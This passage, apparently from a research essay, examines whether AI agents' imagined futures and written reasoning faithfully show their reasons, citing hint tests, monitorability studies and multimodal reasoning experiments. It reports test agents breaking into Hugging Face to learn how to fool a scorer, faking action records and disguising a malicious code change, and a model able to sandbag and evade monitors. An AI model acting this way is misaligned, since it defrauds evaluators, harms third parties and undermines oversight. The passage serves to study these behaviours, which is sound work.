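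Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary blur has no clear structure, whereas these candidates make sense for the task. They also found more candidates in a model trained on reasoning problems than in general video models. This evidence makes random blur an unlikely explanation, but an average of sensible futures would also look sensible. A model that better represents which routes are possible would also produce clearer traces of those routes.

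If the model drops candidates because it has worked out what's wrong with them, it should tend to move from wrong answers to right ones. In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in four open models, including the one Wang and colleagues mainly studied. They decoded 117 examples at seven points during denoising and labeled how the visible solution changed from each point to the next. Between consecutive points, at most 0.9% of examples changed from a wrong solution to a correct one, and up to 24.8% changed from one wrong solution to another. No corrections happened after the fourth of forty steps. In total, these percentages correspond to about 95 changes between wrong solutions, 2 corrections and about 5 changes from a correct solution to a wrong one.

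He and colleagues point out that these models solve few of the problems, so most changes were bound to end in a wrong answer. Their results don't contradict the 72% figure, which counted examples with several visible candidates, whether or not the model settled on the right one. But a faded candidate's replacement usually broke the rules of the task too, so it's hard to assume that the candidate faded because it broke them.

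An observer could test a particular case by generating the maze video many times from different starting noise. If the lower route fades in about half the videos, chance probably decided between the routes. If it nearly always fades but survives after the observer removes a wall blocking it, the wall was the reason. Neither test is possible with a single decoded video. In a robot like Simple-WAM, which acts after one denoising pass, the fading may also come too late to affect the action.

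### Would the rejected future have happened?

An agent can see within seconds whether it correctly imagined the result of its chosen action, but it never sees what its rejected actions would have led to. A robot that avoids a garden because it expects to get stuck in mud will never find out that the ground was dry. Agima's imagined images were accurate enough in Sokoban that replacing them with true ones raised success only from 40% to 43%. In Pacman, where the model also has to predict the ghost's movements, true images raised success from 37% to 81%. Agima's image of the ghost catching the player in a rejected Pacman plan is therefore weaker evidence of what would have happened than its image of a rejected Sokoban push.

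Even when an agent never imagined an alternative, a video model can generate one afterwards. This could help answer questions about what would have changed the agent's choice, because a person can alter the starting image and see how the generated future changes. It works only if the model changes everything the alteration would affect and keeps the rest the same.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested nine open image-to-video models on this in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (October 2026). They built 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off another, such as a collision that knocks one object into a second. They then deleted, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass, and reran the simulation to see what should happen. The change in mass is the hardest to convey because it appears only in the text prompt, not in the starting image.

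The researchers compared the models' videos with the simulations on 225 pairs of original and altered scenes. They measured whether motion started or stopped where the change should have caused it to, and whether motion that the change shouldn't affect stayed the same. If someone removes the ball that would have knocked over a row of blocks, the blocks should stay standing and a pendulum across the room should keep swinging. The models did poorly on both measures.

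The models had trouble with the original scenes too. When the prompt described only the starting situation, the overlap between the generated and the correct motion averaged 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.043 when the motion also had to happen at the right time. Spelling out the chain of events in the prompt helped the models include those events, but the motion remained inaccurate.

These were general video models rather than robot world models trained on actions, and the changes were to the scene rather than the agent's actions. The results therefore bear more directly on "what if there had been a bridge over the lava?" than on "what if the agent had turned right?" A world model trained on many right turns may predict the outcome of another one quite well.

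An inaccurate imagined future can still reveal an agent's reason if the agent used it when choosing. If the robot rejected the garden because its own world model predicted mud, the predicted mud explains the choice even if the ground was dry. If another video model generates a muddy garden a week later, that video may show neither what the robot expected nor what it would have found.

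## How faithfully does verbal reasoning state an agent's reasons?

A robot that reasons in words can write that it is avoiding the garden because of the mud, so a reader doesn't have to search a planner's log for the rejected route or work out whether the mud counted against it. But the robot could be avoiding the garden for a reason other than the one it wrote.

Agents sometimes write down the options they reject. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the reasoning that the agents wrote during the break-in. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

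One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the other agents for their consent. Another agent reasoned that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and vetoed it, so the first agent dropped the idea. A video of an agent not sending an email couldn't show that it had thought of sending one, or why it didn't.

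A different agent considered an experiment that might have revealed how its work would be scored. In a few lines of text, it wrote that the experiment would help in under 5% of cases while the risk to its own score might be over 20%, and it gave this comparison as its reason for dropping the plan.

### What were the Hugging Face agents after?

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which a model has to break into a program through one particular flaw and submit a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the given flaw. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

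The agents' actions suggest an obvious motive for the break-in, which was to steal the answers to a test they were stuck on. OpenAI's early account was similar, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. They also believed, from reading the ExploitGym paper, that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got its flag another way, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. But OpenAI wasn't running such a check, and an agent could have passed just by submitting its flag.

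The agents' motive made sense only given this false belief. Someone who knew how OpenAI scored the test and saw only the agents' actions would have had little reason to suspect that motive. In Davidson's terms, the agents' text stated both the belief and the pro attitude, neither of which could be determined from their actions alone.

To estimate how common each motive was, the investigators took 100 agents that had joined the attack during the busiest hour. They had AI agents read the transcripts and tag every reason they found for joining.

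| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two tags, so we can't tell from the tags alone which motive mattered more. The AI readers also picked a primary motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues add that these two motives are often hard to separate, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn about the scorer.

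The investigators acknowledged that some of this evidence is weak. They didn't have time to inspect the classifications closely. The AI readers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident, and they often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to them. They also couldn't experiment on the model behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had deactivated it. An obvious experiment would have been to tell some agents that nobody would check how they got their flags, and see whether they still targeted Hugging Face.

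Still, there is some reason to believe what the agents wrote. Many tried to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had successfully faked, all in small tests. Yet they didn't seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. The general finding also fits the circumstances, since an agent that thinks no solution exists has little reason to steal one, but the 60–30 split is much less certain.

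### Planting a hint

Researchers can test verbal reasoning more directly by introducing an influence themselves. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask it again, but add that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. If the reasoning discusses only the merits of C, it omits something that affected the model's answer. The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), and Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to newer models that reason at length before answering.

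One difficulty is that a model may give different answers to the same question on different tries, so it might have said C anyway. Guan and colleagues (2026) correct for this by comparing rates over many tries. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, spell out the calculation, which in simplified notation starts from

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

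where p₁ is how often the model answers C with the hint and p₀ is how often it does so without. If p₁ is 80% and p₀ is 20%, R is 0.75. At least three quarters of the C answers given with the hint then depended on it, assuming that the hint doesn't make the model less likely to reach C on other grounds. Now suppose the model acknowledges the hint's influence in only 30% of those C answers. Its score is 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, so it acknowledges the hint at 40% of the minimum rate at which the hint must have mattered.

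This doesn't reveal which of the C answers depended on the hint. A researcher can therefore show that a model's text is unreliable in general, but can only estimate how likely it is that the hint influenced a particular answer.

It is also hard to decide what counts as acknowledging an influence. A model can mention that the user is a conservative, then argue for the conservative position throughout without ever writing that it has decided to suit the user. It passes the usual test because it mentioned the cue. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter test that looked for a stated intention to tailor the answer, which is closer to a reason than a passing mention is.

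They built 5,000 test cases with a cue about the user's preferences and 100 without. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue is either a plain summary of the user's leanings or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model must infer them. The same wording appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

If f is the share of answers that follow the cue, and v is the share of those in which the model states its intention, then the share that follow the cue silently is

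f(1 − v)

For example, if the model follows the cue in half of its answers and states its intention to do so in 60% of those, it follows the cue without stating that intention in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers.

All 15 tested models stated the intention less often when the cue came from a tool than from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when they could read it in a summary. The gap between user and tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. There was also a gap in how often models followed a cue without saying so, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed this second gap in seven models, but in Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because the model began to follow the user's cues silently too.

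Some answers that matched the cue without acknowledging it may have matched by luck, since each preference had only two sides. In every condition, between 43% and 58% of answers matched. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model hadn't taken a side when there was no cue. But the cue may still have had no effect on some of the matching answers, and then the model had nothing to acknowledge. If cues from tools also had less influence, luck would explain some of the gap as well.

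Even so, the pattern is a problem for understanding agents, because they get much of their information from tools. The Hugging Face agents learned about one another's plans through tools. If they resembled the models in Gema and colleagues' tests, the table of their motives may understate how much they were influenced by what other agents told them.

### Cutting and editing the text

A hint test checks whether a model's written reasoning leaves something out. Researchers also cut the reasoning short or change it to test whether it affects the answer at all, an approach that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023.

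Suppose an agent at the fork in the mine writes: "There is ore on the left. There is lava on the right. Lava would end the run. I'll go left." The researchers make it choose before it writes anything, then again after each of the first three sentences. If it picks left every time, it had probably settled on left before it began and wrote the text as a justification. If it picks at random until it has written about the lava, the text influenced its choice.

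In the editing version, the researchers change "There is lava on the right" to "There is a bridge over the lava on the right" and let the agent continue from there. If the agent now goes right, what it wrote about the right-hand tunnel affected its choice.

Both tests can mislead. An agent that goes left despite the edit may have looked at the screen again, seen no bridge and sensibly ignored the false sentence. If an agent changes course, that shows only that its text is a cause of the action. Like the video of the red cup, the text can cause an action without stating the reason for it. The agent might have gone right because the edited sentence was longer, or because "bridge" often comes before "right" in its training data.

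Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say*, cite recent work that found that many faithfulness metrics have limited power to diagnose causes. A low score is still a warning, but a high score means only that the text passed a particular test, which researchers need to name.

Researchers can also interfere with the network rather than the text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a version of the language model DeepSeek pieces of computer code and asked whether they had security flaws. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that was associated with its having written that the code had a flaw, then suppressed that pattern as the model worked. This changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns.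 It also removed the statement identifying a flaw from 13 of the 27 texts that had contained one. This is some evidence that the pattern contributes to both the text and the verdict, although the effect on verdicts was only borderline statistically significant.

The researchers then tested whether a monitor could tell if the model's analyses were right. They gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the verdict and the correct answer. The jury put 42% of the analyses into the right category, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, the jury accepted the model's claim that hidden null characters would make a program overflow its memory, which is impossible in that code. Across analyses from three models, the jury labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A human expert who saw the same material agreed moderately well with the study's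 human labels.

In the second study, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, and seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the network for the hint's effect failed. The study therefore left open whether the model's written reasoning was faithful.

Both studies are small, but the code study bears on the Hugging Face investigation, which also relied on AI readers. An AI reader could misread an agent's motive even if the agent wrote it down honestly. Wijk and colleagues found a case in which an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description, and the AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

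### When a model can't do without the text

Hint tests arguably make verbal reasoning look worse than it is. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so a task that needs more requires it to store intermediate results in the text it writes. Following a professor's hint takes so little computation that a model can do it without writing anything down, but planning a long, complicated sabotage probably takes enough that the model may have to write out part of the plan.

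Korbak and colleagues (2025) and Emmons and colleagues (2025) both distinguish tasks that require written reasoning from those that don't. Emmons and colleagues argued that the failures in earlier studies came from tasks that models could do without written reasoning, so the reasoning they wrote could be a rationalization. When they set tasks that did require written reasoning, monitors caught nearly everything. Bürger and colleagues have since challenged the argument by showing that a model's written reasoning can omit an influence on its answer even when the model couldn't have reached that answer without it.

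How much monitorability helps explain why a model acted also depends on what the monitor is trying to predict. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues distinguish three targets. A monitor might try to predict an outcome, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task. It might try to reconstruct the process, such as whether the model used a certain theorem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026), among others, have studied this with harmless tasks. Finally, it might try to identify what influenced the model's answer. Only this third target concerns the model's reasons, and success at the other two doesn't guarantee success here. For example, if a model writes "I'll hard-code the expected output", a monitor can tell that it is cheating, but not whether it is cheating because it can't solve the problem or because cheating is faster.

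Reading a model's reasoning clearly helps to detect misbehavior. OpenAI built 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found that monitoring the reasoning was far more effective than monitoring outputs alone. Gema and colleagues' results were less uniform. When GPT-5.6-Luna was the monitor, seeing the reasoning detectably helped it spot that a model was following a preference if the cue came from the user, but not if it came from a tool.

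The reasoning of the newest models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks unnoticed.

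OpenAI cautioned that the evidence that Astra could evade its monitors came largely from tests in which people instructed the model to do so. It also said that it had seen no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. But monitorability also fell on OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the system card as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths", so Astra's lower score isn't simply a result of writing less.

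Other developers have reported similar problems. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what companies had disclosed up to mid-October. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models. These findings come mainly from the companies' private evaluations, which outsiders can't easily repeat or compare.

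Davies and Bearman also report that Astra can do a greatly expanded set of tasks without written reasoning. This matters more for the argument from necessity than any single test score, because a model that can do more of its work internally needs written reasoning for fewer of its decisions, and may write less of what an observer would need to explain them.

### Robots that don't do what they write

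Some robots also reason in words before they move. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and a reasoning VLA writes a plan first. A robot's text is in one respect easier to check than a digital agent's, because anyone can watch whether the robot does what the plan describes.

Verbal reasoning often doesn't state an agent's reasons faithfully. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to put soup and butter in a basket. The robot writes that it now needs to pick up the soup, then grasps the cream cheese. For familiar tasks in one of the paper's training sets, the written plans were all correct, and most failures came from the part of the model that produces the movements.

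The way these robots learn helps to explain the mismatch. Their training minimizes a weighted sum of two errors:

error = λ₁ × (error in the text) + λ₂ × (error in the movements)

The first term compares the robot's plan with a written example, and the second compares its movements with a human demonstration. The robot takes its plan as input when it chooses its movements, but neither term penalizes it for grasping something other than what it wrote.

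Wu and colleagues added a selection step without changing the model. The robot writes its plan, then generates several sequences of movements. A simulator predicts where each would lead, and a vision-language model picks the one whose outcome best matches the plan. This improved success by 8% on familiar tasks, and by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined learned skills in new ways.

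The selection step also makes the text a cause of the robot's action by design. If the robot rejects a sequence that ends with the cream cheese in the basket, it does so because that outcome doesn't match its text. An observer can then find the rejected future in the log and know why the robot rejected it.

However, Wu and colleagues count a plan as faithful if the robot's movements achieve what the plan describes, which is a narrower standard than reflecting how the robot decided. "Now I need to pick up the soup" states what the robot is about to do but not why the soup comes before the butter, and there may be no reason beyond the order in the demonstrations. Gemini, rather than the people who gave the demonstrations, wrote the robot's example plans after processing the videos, and the researchers checked them for quality. The robot therefore learned to write the sort of plan that an onlooker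 would attribute to the demonstrator.

### Useful reasoning in self-driving cars

A car's written reasoning might improve its driving without revealing how it decided. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning that leads to better decisions "functional", to distinguish it from faithful reasoning. They write a reasoning car's behavior as

p(a,z|o) = p(a|z,o) p(z|o)

where o is what the car's cameras show, z is its written reasoning and a is the path it plans to drive. This has the same form as the equation for robots that generate a video and then infer their actions, with text in place of the video, so it too holds even if the car ignores what it has written.

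The researchers began with Alpamayo, a family of driving models that write an explanation before planning a path. They compared a version trained on annotated examples with one that was then trained further with reinforcement learning. For each of 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's planned path was closer to an expert driver's.

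Reinforcement learning often improved the car's path even when the text stayed the same or got worse. The car's sideways position improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the new text, but it also improved when neither text fitted the scene, and in some cases where the older text was better. Foutter and colleagues call the link between good text and good driving weak and inconclusive, which seems right for 200 scenes split into several categories.

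A text can also misdescribe the scene and still give the car's true reason. If a car on an empty road writes that there is a pedestrian ahead, and brakes because of this, the text correctly explains the braking even though no pedestrian is there. The annotator's judgments are therefore evidence of the text's accuracy, and only indirectly of its faithfulness.

The researchers describe a direct test of faithfulness, which is to change what a car has written and see whether its path changes. Suppose the car has written that it will keep to its lane. We replace this with "turn right" and leave the camera image alone. If the text determines the path, the car must turn right, even though everything it sees favors going straight. The researchers consider this test generally impractical to build into training, so they use a set of consistency checks instead.

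When a car meets a fallen tree, for example, it writes a description of the scene, a justification and a maneuver, and then plans a path. Five checks test whether the description fits the image, the justification follows from the description, the maneuver follows from the justification, the path matches the maneuver, and the path matches the justification. A text must pass all five. If each check succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 59% of texts (0.9⁵) would pass.

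The researchers trained a critic called Pinocchio to estimate how consistent a text is, and rewarded the car's model for high scores. On driving benchmarks not used in training, this improved faithfulness by 4% over a leading method that rewards agreement between text and action, and by 18% over training on path errors alone. Driving performance stayed about the same.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a text that is faithful by their definition must pass all the checks, but they point out that an unfaithful text can pass them too. A car could plan its path from the camera image alone and still write a perfectly consistent account of that path. Rewarding consistency may even make this harder to notice, because it removes the contradictions that would have revealed it.

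Their test on altered scenes gives stronger evidence that the car responds to what it writes about. They edited the images, for example by removing the fallen tree, after which the car should drive straight on. In a set of rare, artificial scenes, the model trained with Pinocchio was 1.6 times as responsive to such changes as a leading alternative. If the car stops changing lanes once the tree is gone, the tree affected its path. But the text and the path could each have responded to the tree separately, so only the overwriting test would show that the path depended on the text.

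### Which of these faults do pictures share?

An engineer can decode a video of Dreamer's imagined future after Dreamer has acted, and a language model can likewise write a justification for a choice it has, in effect, already made. The timing is easier to see with the video, because a language model's justification appears before its answer even when it played no part in producing that answer. The order of the text therefore doesn't show whether the justification influenced the answer.

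Imagined futures and verbal reasoning both leave things out, but for different reasons. An imagined frame of a cup can't show that the robot knows the cup is glued down. A model could easily write "I'm favoring this side because the user's emails suggest that she agrees with it", but Gema and colleagues found that models often don't. Because words can state such a reason, we are more tempted to treat its absence as evidence that it played no part. The hint tests show that this inference is unsafe, so an agent that never mentions money may still have been thinking about it.

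Training can make verbal reasoning or imagined futures look better without making them more faithful. Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing certain content in a model's reasoning may teach it to hide bad intentions rather than give them up. Dreamer's decoder faces less of this risk because it learns only to match images. But if engineers trained a video model on people's ratings, it could learn to generate reassuring futures. The risk remains even with an accurate predictor if people's ratings decide which plan is chosen, as in the SmartVault.

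An agent can state a false motive in words but not in a rendered future, because the frames don't state a purpose. A rendered future can still be wrong about what will happen, and a viewer can draw the wrong conclusion about why the agent wants it. The Hugging Face agent that submitted a malicious change to the company's code described the change as temporary network diagnostics. Investigators could compare that description with the agent's private reasoning and with what the change did. They would have had much less to go on if the private reasoning had repeated the same story.

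People can at least test a stated motive. If a robot writes that it is avoiding the garden because of the mud, its owner can lay a dry path and see whether the robot takes it.

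## When a model reasons in both words and pictures, which does it rely on?

The dry path can show whether mud affects the robot's choice, but not whether the robot relied on its written reasoning, on a picture of the muddy garden or on neither. Models that combine words and pictures in the same chain of reasoning allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can change either one, leave the other alone and see whether the answer changes.

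These chains can contain three kinds of picture. A retrieved crop is an enlarged piece of an image the model was given, so it shows only what is already in that image and is never an imagined future. A generated thinking image is a new picture that the model draws, or has an image generator draw, as a step in its reasoning. It is sometimes an imagined future, such as a sheet of paper after someone unfolds it, but it can also be a new view of the present, such as a room seen from above. A simulated future, which an agent requests before it acts, shows what a world model predicts an action would lead to, so it is always an imagined future.

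### Swapping the crop, then changing the words

Suppose someone gives a model a large photograph of a street and asks what color a distant cart is. The model writes that it needs a closer look, calls a zoom tool, receives a cropped image and answers. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that work this way, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner.

In one test, the researchers swapped each crop for one from the wrong part of the photograph and left the text unchanged. In the other, they kept the crop and had the language model GPT-4o insert one mistake into the text so that it would support a wrong answer option. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after each change. VSTAR is a benchmark of questions about small objects in detailed images, and HR-Bench uses images in 4K and 8K resolution.

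| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy before | Effect of wrong crop | Effect of error in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSTAR | DeepEyes | 89.00% | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| VSTAR | Pixel-Reasoner | 87.43% | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| HR-Bench 4K | DeepEyes | 76.25% | −0.75 | −13.25 |
| HR-Bench 4K | Pixel-Reasoner | 76.06% | −0.14 | −4.51 |
| HR-Bench 8K | DeepEyes | 70.75% | +0.12 | −9.00 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Pixel-Reasoner | 73.72% | −0.55 | −3.16 |

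All the effects of the text errors were statistically significant, but none of the effects of the wrong crops were. Replacing the crops with random noise made just as little difference.

Many of the crops had nothing useful in them to begin with. GPT-4o got 41% of the VSTAR questions right when it saw only Pixel-Reasoner's crops, while Pixel-Reasoner itself got 87% right. Pixel-Reasoner could still see the full photograph and probably took many of its answers from it.

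The two tests aren't quite equal, though, because a wrong crop only removes evidence, while the error in the text points to a particular wrong answer. A doctored crop in which the green cart is black would be a closer match. Keeping the text fixed also hides any influence a crop has through the words that follow it. If a model looks at the right crop and writes "the cart is green", and the researchers keep that sentence, swapping the crop afterwards is unlikely to change the answer. So the crops added little to what the models could get from the text and the full photograph, but they may have helped shape the text.

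Liu and colleagues blame the models' reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and the use of the zoom tool, but not crops that showed anything relevant. A model could therefore earn the full reward by cropping an arbitrary patch and working out the answer in text. To check this, they trained models from the same starting point with different rewards. Only 8% of the VSTAR crops were enough to answer the question when the model was trained with Pixel-Reasoner's reward, which encourages zooming, compared with 29% when it was rewarded only for correct answers and correct format.

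Their remedy adds a term to the reward:

reward = correctness + format + 0.5 × s × m

Here s is 1 if a second model can answer the question from the crops alone and 0 otherwise, and m is larger for smaller crops. The researchers included m because a model trained without it learned to "crop" the entire image, usually twice.

With the full reward, 76% of the VSTAR crops were enough to answer the question. The effect of a wrong crop on VSTAR grew to 3.66 points, or about seven answers out of some 190. But the effect of an error in the text also grew, to 17.80 points, so the text still had about five times the effect of the crop, as in Pixel-Reasoner. The remedy made the crops much better evidence for a person checking the answer, but only slightly more important to how the model reached it.

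### How a thinking image becomes a decoration

A model could ignore a crop because it already has the whole photograph, but a picture of something it hasn't been shown ought to be harder to ignore. Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How and What to Imagine?* with BAGEL, a unified multimodal model, which is a single network that generates both text and images. They gave it two photographs of a room taken from different positions and asked questions such as which side of the sofa the lamp is on. Before answering, BAGEL drew a panorama that joined the two views.

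The usual training compares BAGEL's panorama with a correct one, and its answer with the correct answer. As with the robots that write one plan and carry out another, nothing in this training makes one output depend on the other. BAGEL can therefore learn to draw good panoramas but answer directly from the photographs, without using the panoramas.

The researchers' solution, View Dropout, hides a rectangle covering half of one photograph during training. The rectangle is hidden only from the part of the process that produces the answer, while the part that draws the panorama still receives the full input. If the lamp is in the hidden half, the answer can depend on the lamp only through the panorama.

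The hiding works through attention, the mechanism by which a network decides how much each token draws on the others. Roughly, each weight is proportional to

exp(score + M)

where the score measures how relevant one token is to another. M is normally 0. For the hidden part of the photograph it is −∞, which makes the weight zero. The researchers trained BAGEL without any hiding for the first 500 steps and phased it in over the next 1,500, because a model can't learn to use its panoramas before it can draw them.

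To test whether the finished models used their panoramas, they let each model draw one, then blocked it from using the panorama when answering, while leaving both photographs fully visible. The model with the usual training lost almost no accuracy. The model trained with View Dropout lost more on three of the four benchmarks, so it had been relying on its panorama even though it no longer had to.

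A model can attend heavily to an image and still give the same answer without it, so measuring attention alone would have been misleading. When answering, the conventionally trained model directed 63.6% of its image attention to its own panorama, compared with 65.2% for the model trained with View Dropout.

On five benchmarks of real scenes, average accuracy was 40.0% with panoramas and View Dropout, 37.6% with panoramas alone and 35.1% for a version trained to answer directly. The quality of the panoramas probably limited the gain. In simulated rooms, correct panoramas raised the accuracy of another, larger model by almost 11 points, but panoramas drawn by BAGEL didn't raise it.

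### When the picture matters too much

A thinking image can also make an answer worse. In *Can Image Generation Help Visual Reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) had models describe, in a sentence or two, a picture that would help with a question. An image generator drew the picture, and the model then answered with the original image, its own description and the new picture in its context. Across 13 model-generator pairs and ten tasks, this process lowered accuracy in 106 of 130 comparisons, by 3.7 points on average. The losses were largest on VSTAR, at 21 points on average. In one example, the question was about a small blue stool, but the generator drew a large white one instead.

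These losses could have come from the extra step of writing a description, so the researchers also kept the description fixed and changed only what came after it. On VSTAR, the model Qwen3-VL 8B got 60.2% of answers right with its description alone, 58.6% with a second copy of the original image and 49.7% with a generated picture. The generated picture clearly influenced the answers, since adding it to the description turned 28 correct answers into wrong ones and 8 wrong answers into correct ones.

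A wrong crop made almost no difference on VSTAR, while a bad drawing did a lot of damage. One likely reason is that a crop from the wrong place looks irrelevant, whereas an edited copy of the scene looks like good evidence about the stool. The models also differ, since DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner had learned that they could succeed without useful crops, while Yu and colleagues told their models to use evidence from every image.

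Many of these pictures were bad because the written description was poor. The researchers labeled a sample of failures by hand and traced 66% to the description, 28% to the drawing and 6% to the final answer. On 43 questions where the description asked for a close-up, accuracy was 72% when the close-up was cropped from the original image and 51% when a generator drew it.

Drawing seemed to help consistently on only one of the ten tasks, judging whether an object would fit in a given place. Accuracy rose for 12 of the 13 pairs, by up to 23.8 points. This task comes closest to imagining a future, since the generator can draw the object where it would go. But when the researchers kept the description fixed for one pair, the picture added only 1.9 points, with a margin of error from −5.7 to +8.6. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from describing the picture rather than seeing it.

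### Where the answer first appears

Some image generators appear to reason because they can take a picture of a printed question and return it with the answer filled in. *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) investigates where those answers come from. Each test card has a question, such as a sum or a request for a fact, above an empty box. The generator receives the card and a standard instruction to complete the task.

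Many image generators come with a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands the user's request before the generator starts to draw. Qwen-Image-2.1 filled in 86.0% of the cards correctly with a rewriter and none without one. When the researchers kept the rewritten prompt but deleted the answer from it, the score was again zero. The pattern was the same for a video generator, MiniMax-H3, which scored 98.3% with the rewritten prompt, 1.4% without a rewriter and zero with the answer deleted.

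SenseNova, a unified model, can reason in text before it generates a picture. When the text contained the correct answer, 99% of the pictures were correct, compared with 10% when it didn't. An observer who wants to know how such a system reached its answer therefore has to read the text, because the picture only reproduces the answer reached there.

Chu and colleagues also decoded tokens from the numbers that Qwen-Image-2.1's text encoder passes to its generator. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the ten most likely tokens included the start of the correct answer, but the generator didn't draw any of these answers. As with the robot's glued cup, the model's internal state contained information that the picture didn't show.

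Further training taught these generators to copy a string already on the card, with 80% to 93% accuracy, but not to reason. They still got at most 2% of the sums and factual questions right. The researchers couldn't run the same tests on the best commercial systems, such as GPT-Image-2.5, because users can't switch off the rewriting. Sums and facts are also a hard test for pictures because they are so well suited to words and digits.

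### Folding paper and tracking balls

Other tasks suit pictures better. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, trained versions of BAGEL to track a changing scene by drawing it, by describing it in text, or without recording it at all. In one task, someone folds a sheet of paper, punches holes in it and unfolds it, and the model has to count the holes. The version that draws generates a picture of the sheet after each unfolding, while the one that writes fills in a grid of symbols.

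Drawing gave clearly better results on paper folding. It also helped with following a series of changes to a group of objects, predicting where a bouncing ball would go, working out how a stack of cubes looks from another side, and answering some questions about real rooms. On paper folding, the version that draws needed less than a quarter as many training examples to match the version that writes. On the largest stacks of cubes, which were bigger than any in training, the version that draws was about 10% more accurate. Its drawings of the stacks had the right shape more than half the time, while the views the other version wrote in symbols were almost never right.

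For the bouncing ball and the series of changes, the researchers left out the version that describes each state in text, because they judged that models couldn't give exact coordinates reliably enough. Those tests compare drawing the scene with not recording it, so they can't show that pictures work better than a good written record. All the comparisons are also between separately trained models, so, as with the similar comparisons of robot policies, a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that a model relies on the picture when it answers.

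Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains. One is that pictures are more informative about shape and position. In simplified form, they prove that

benefit ≤ the smaller of A and B

where the benefit is how much the record of the scene reduces uncertainty about the next step of reasoning. A is how much the record reveals about the true state of the scene, and B is how much the next step depends on that state. A detailed drawing of a maze is high on A, but a model that has to find its way out needs to know little more than its current position, so B is low.

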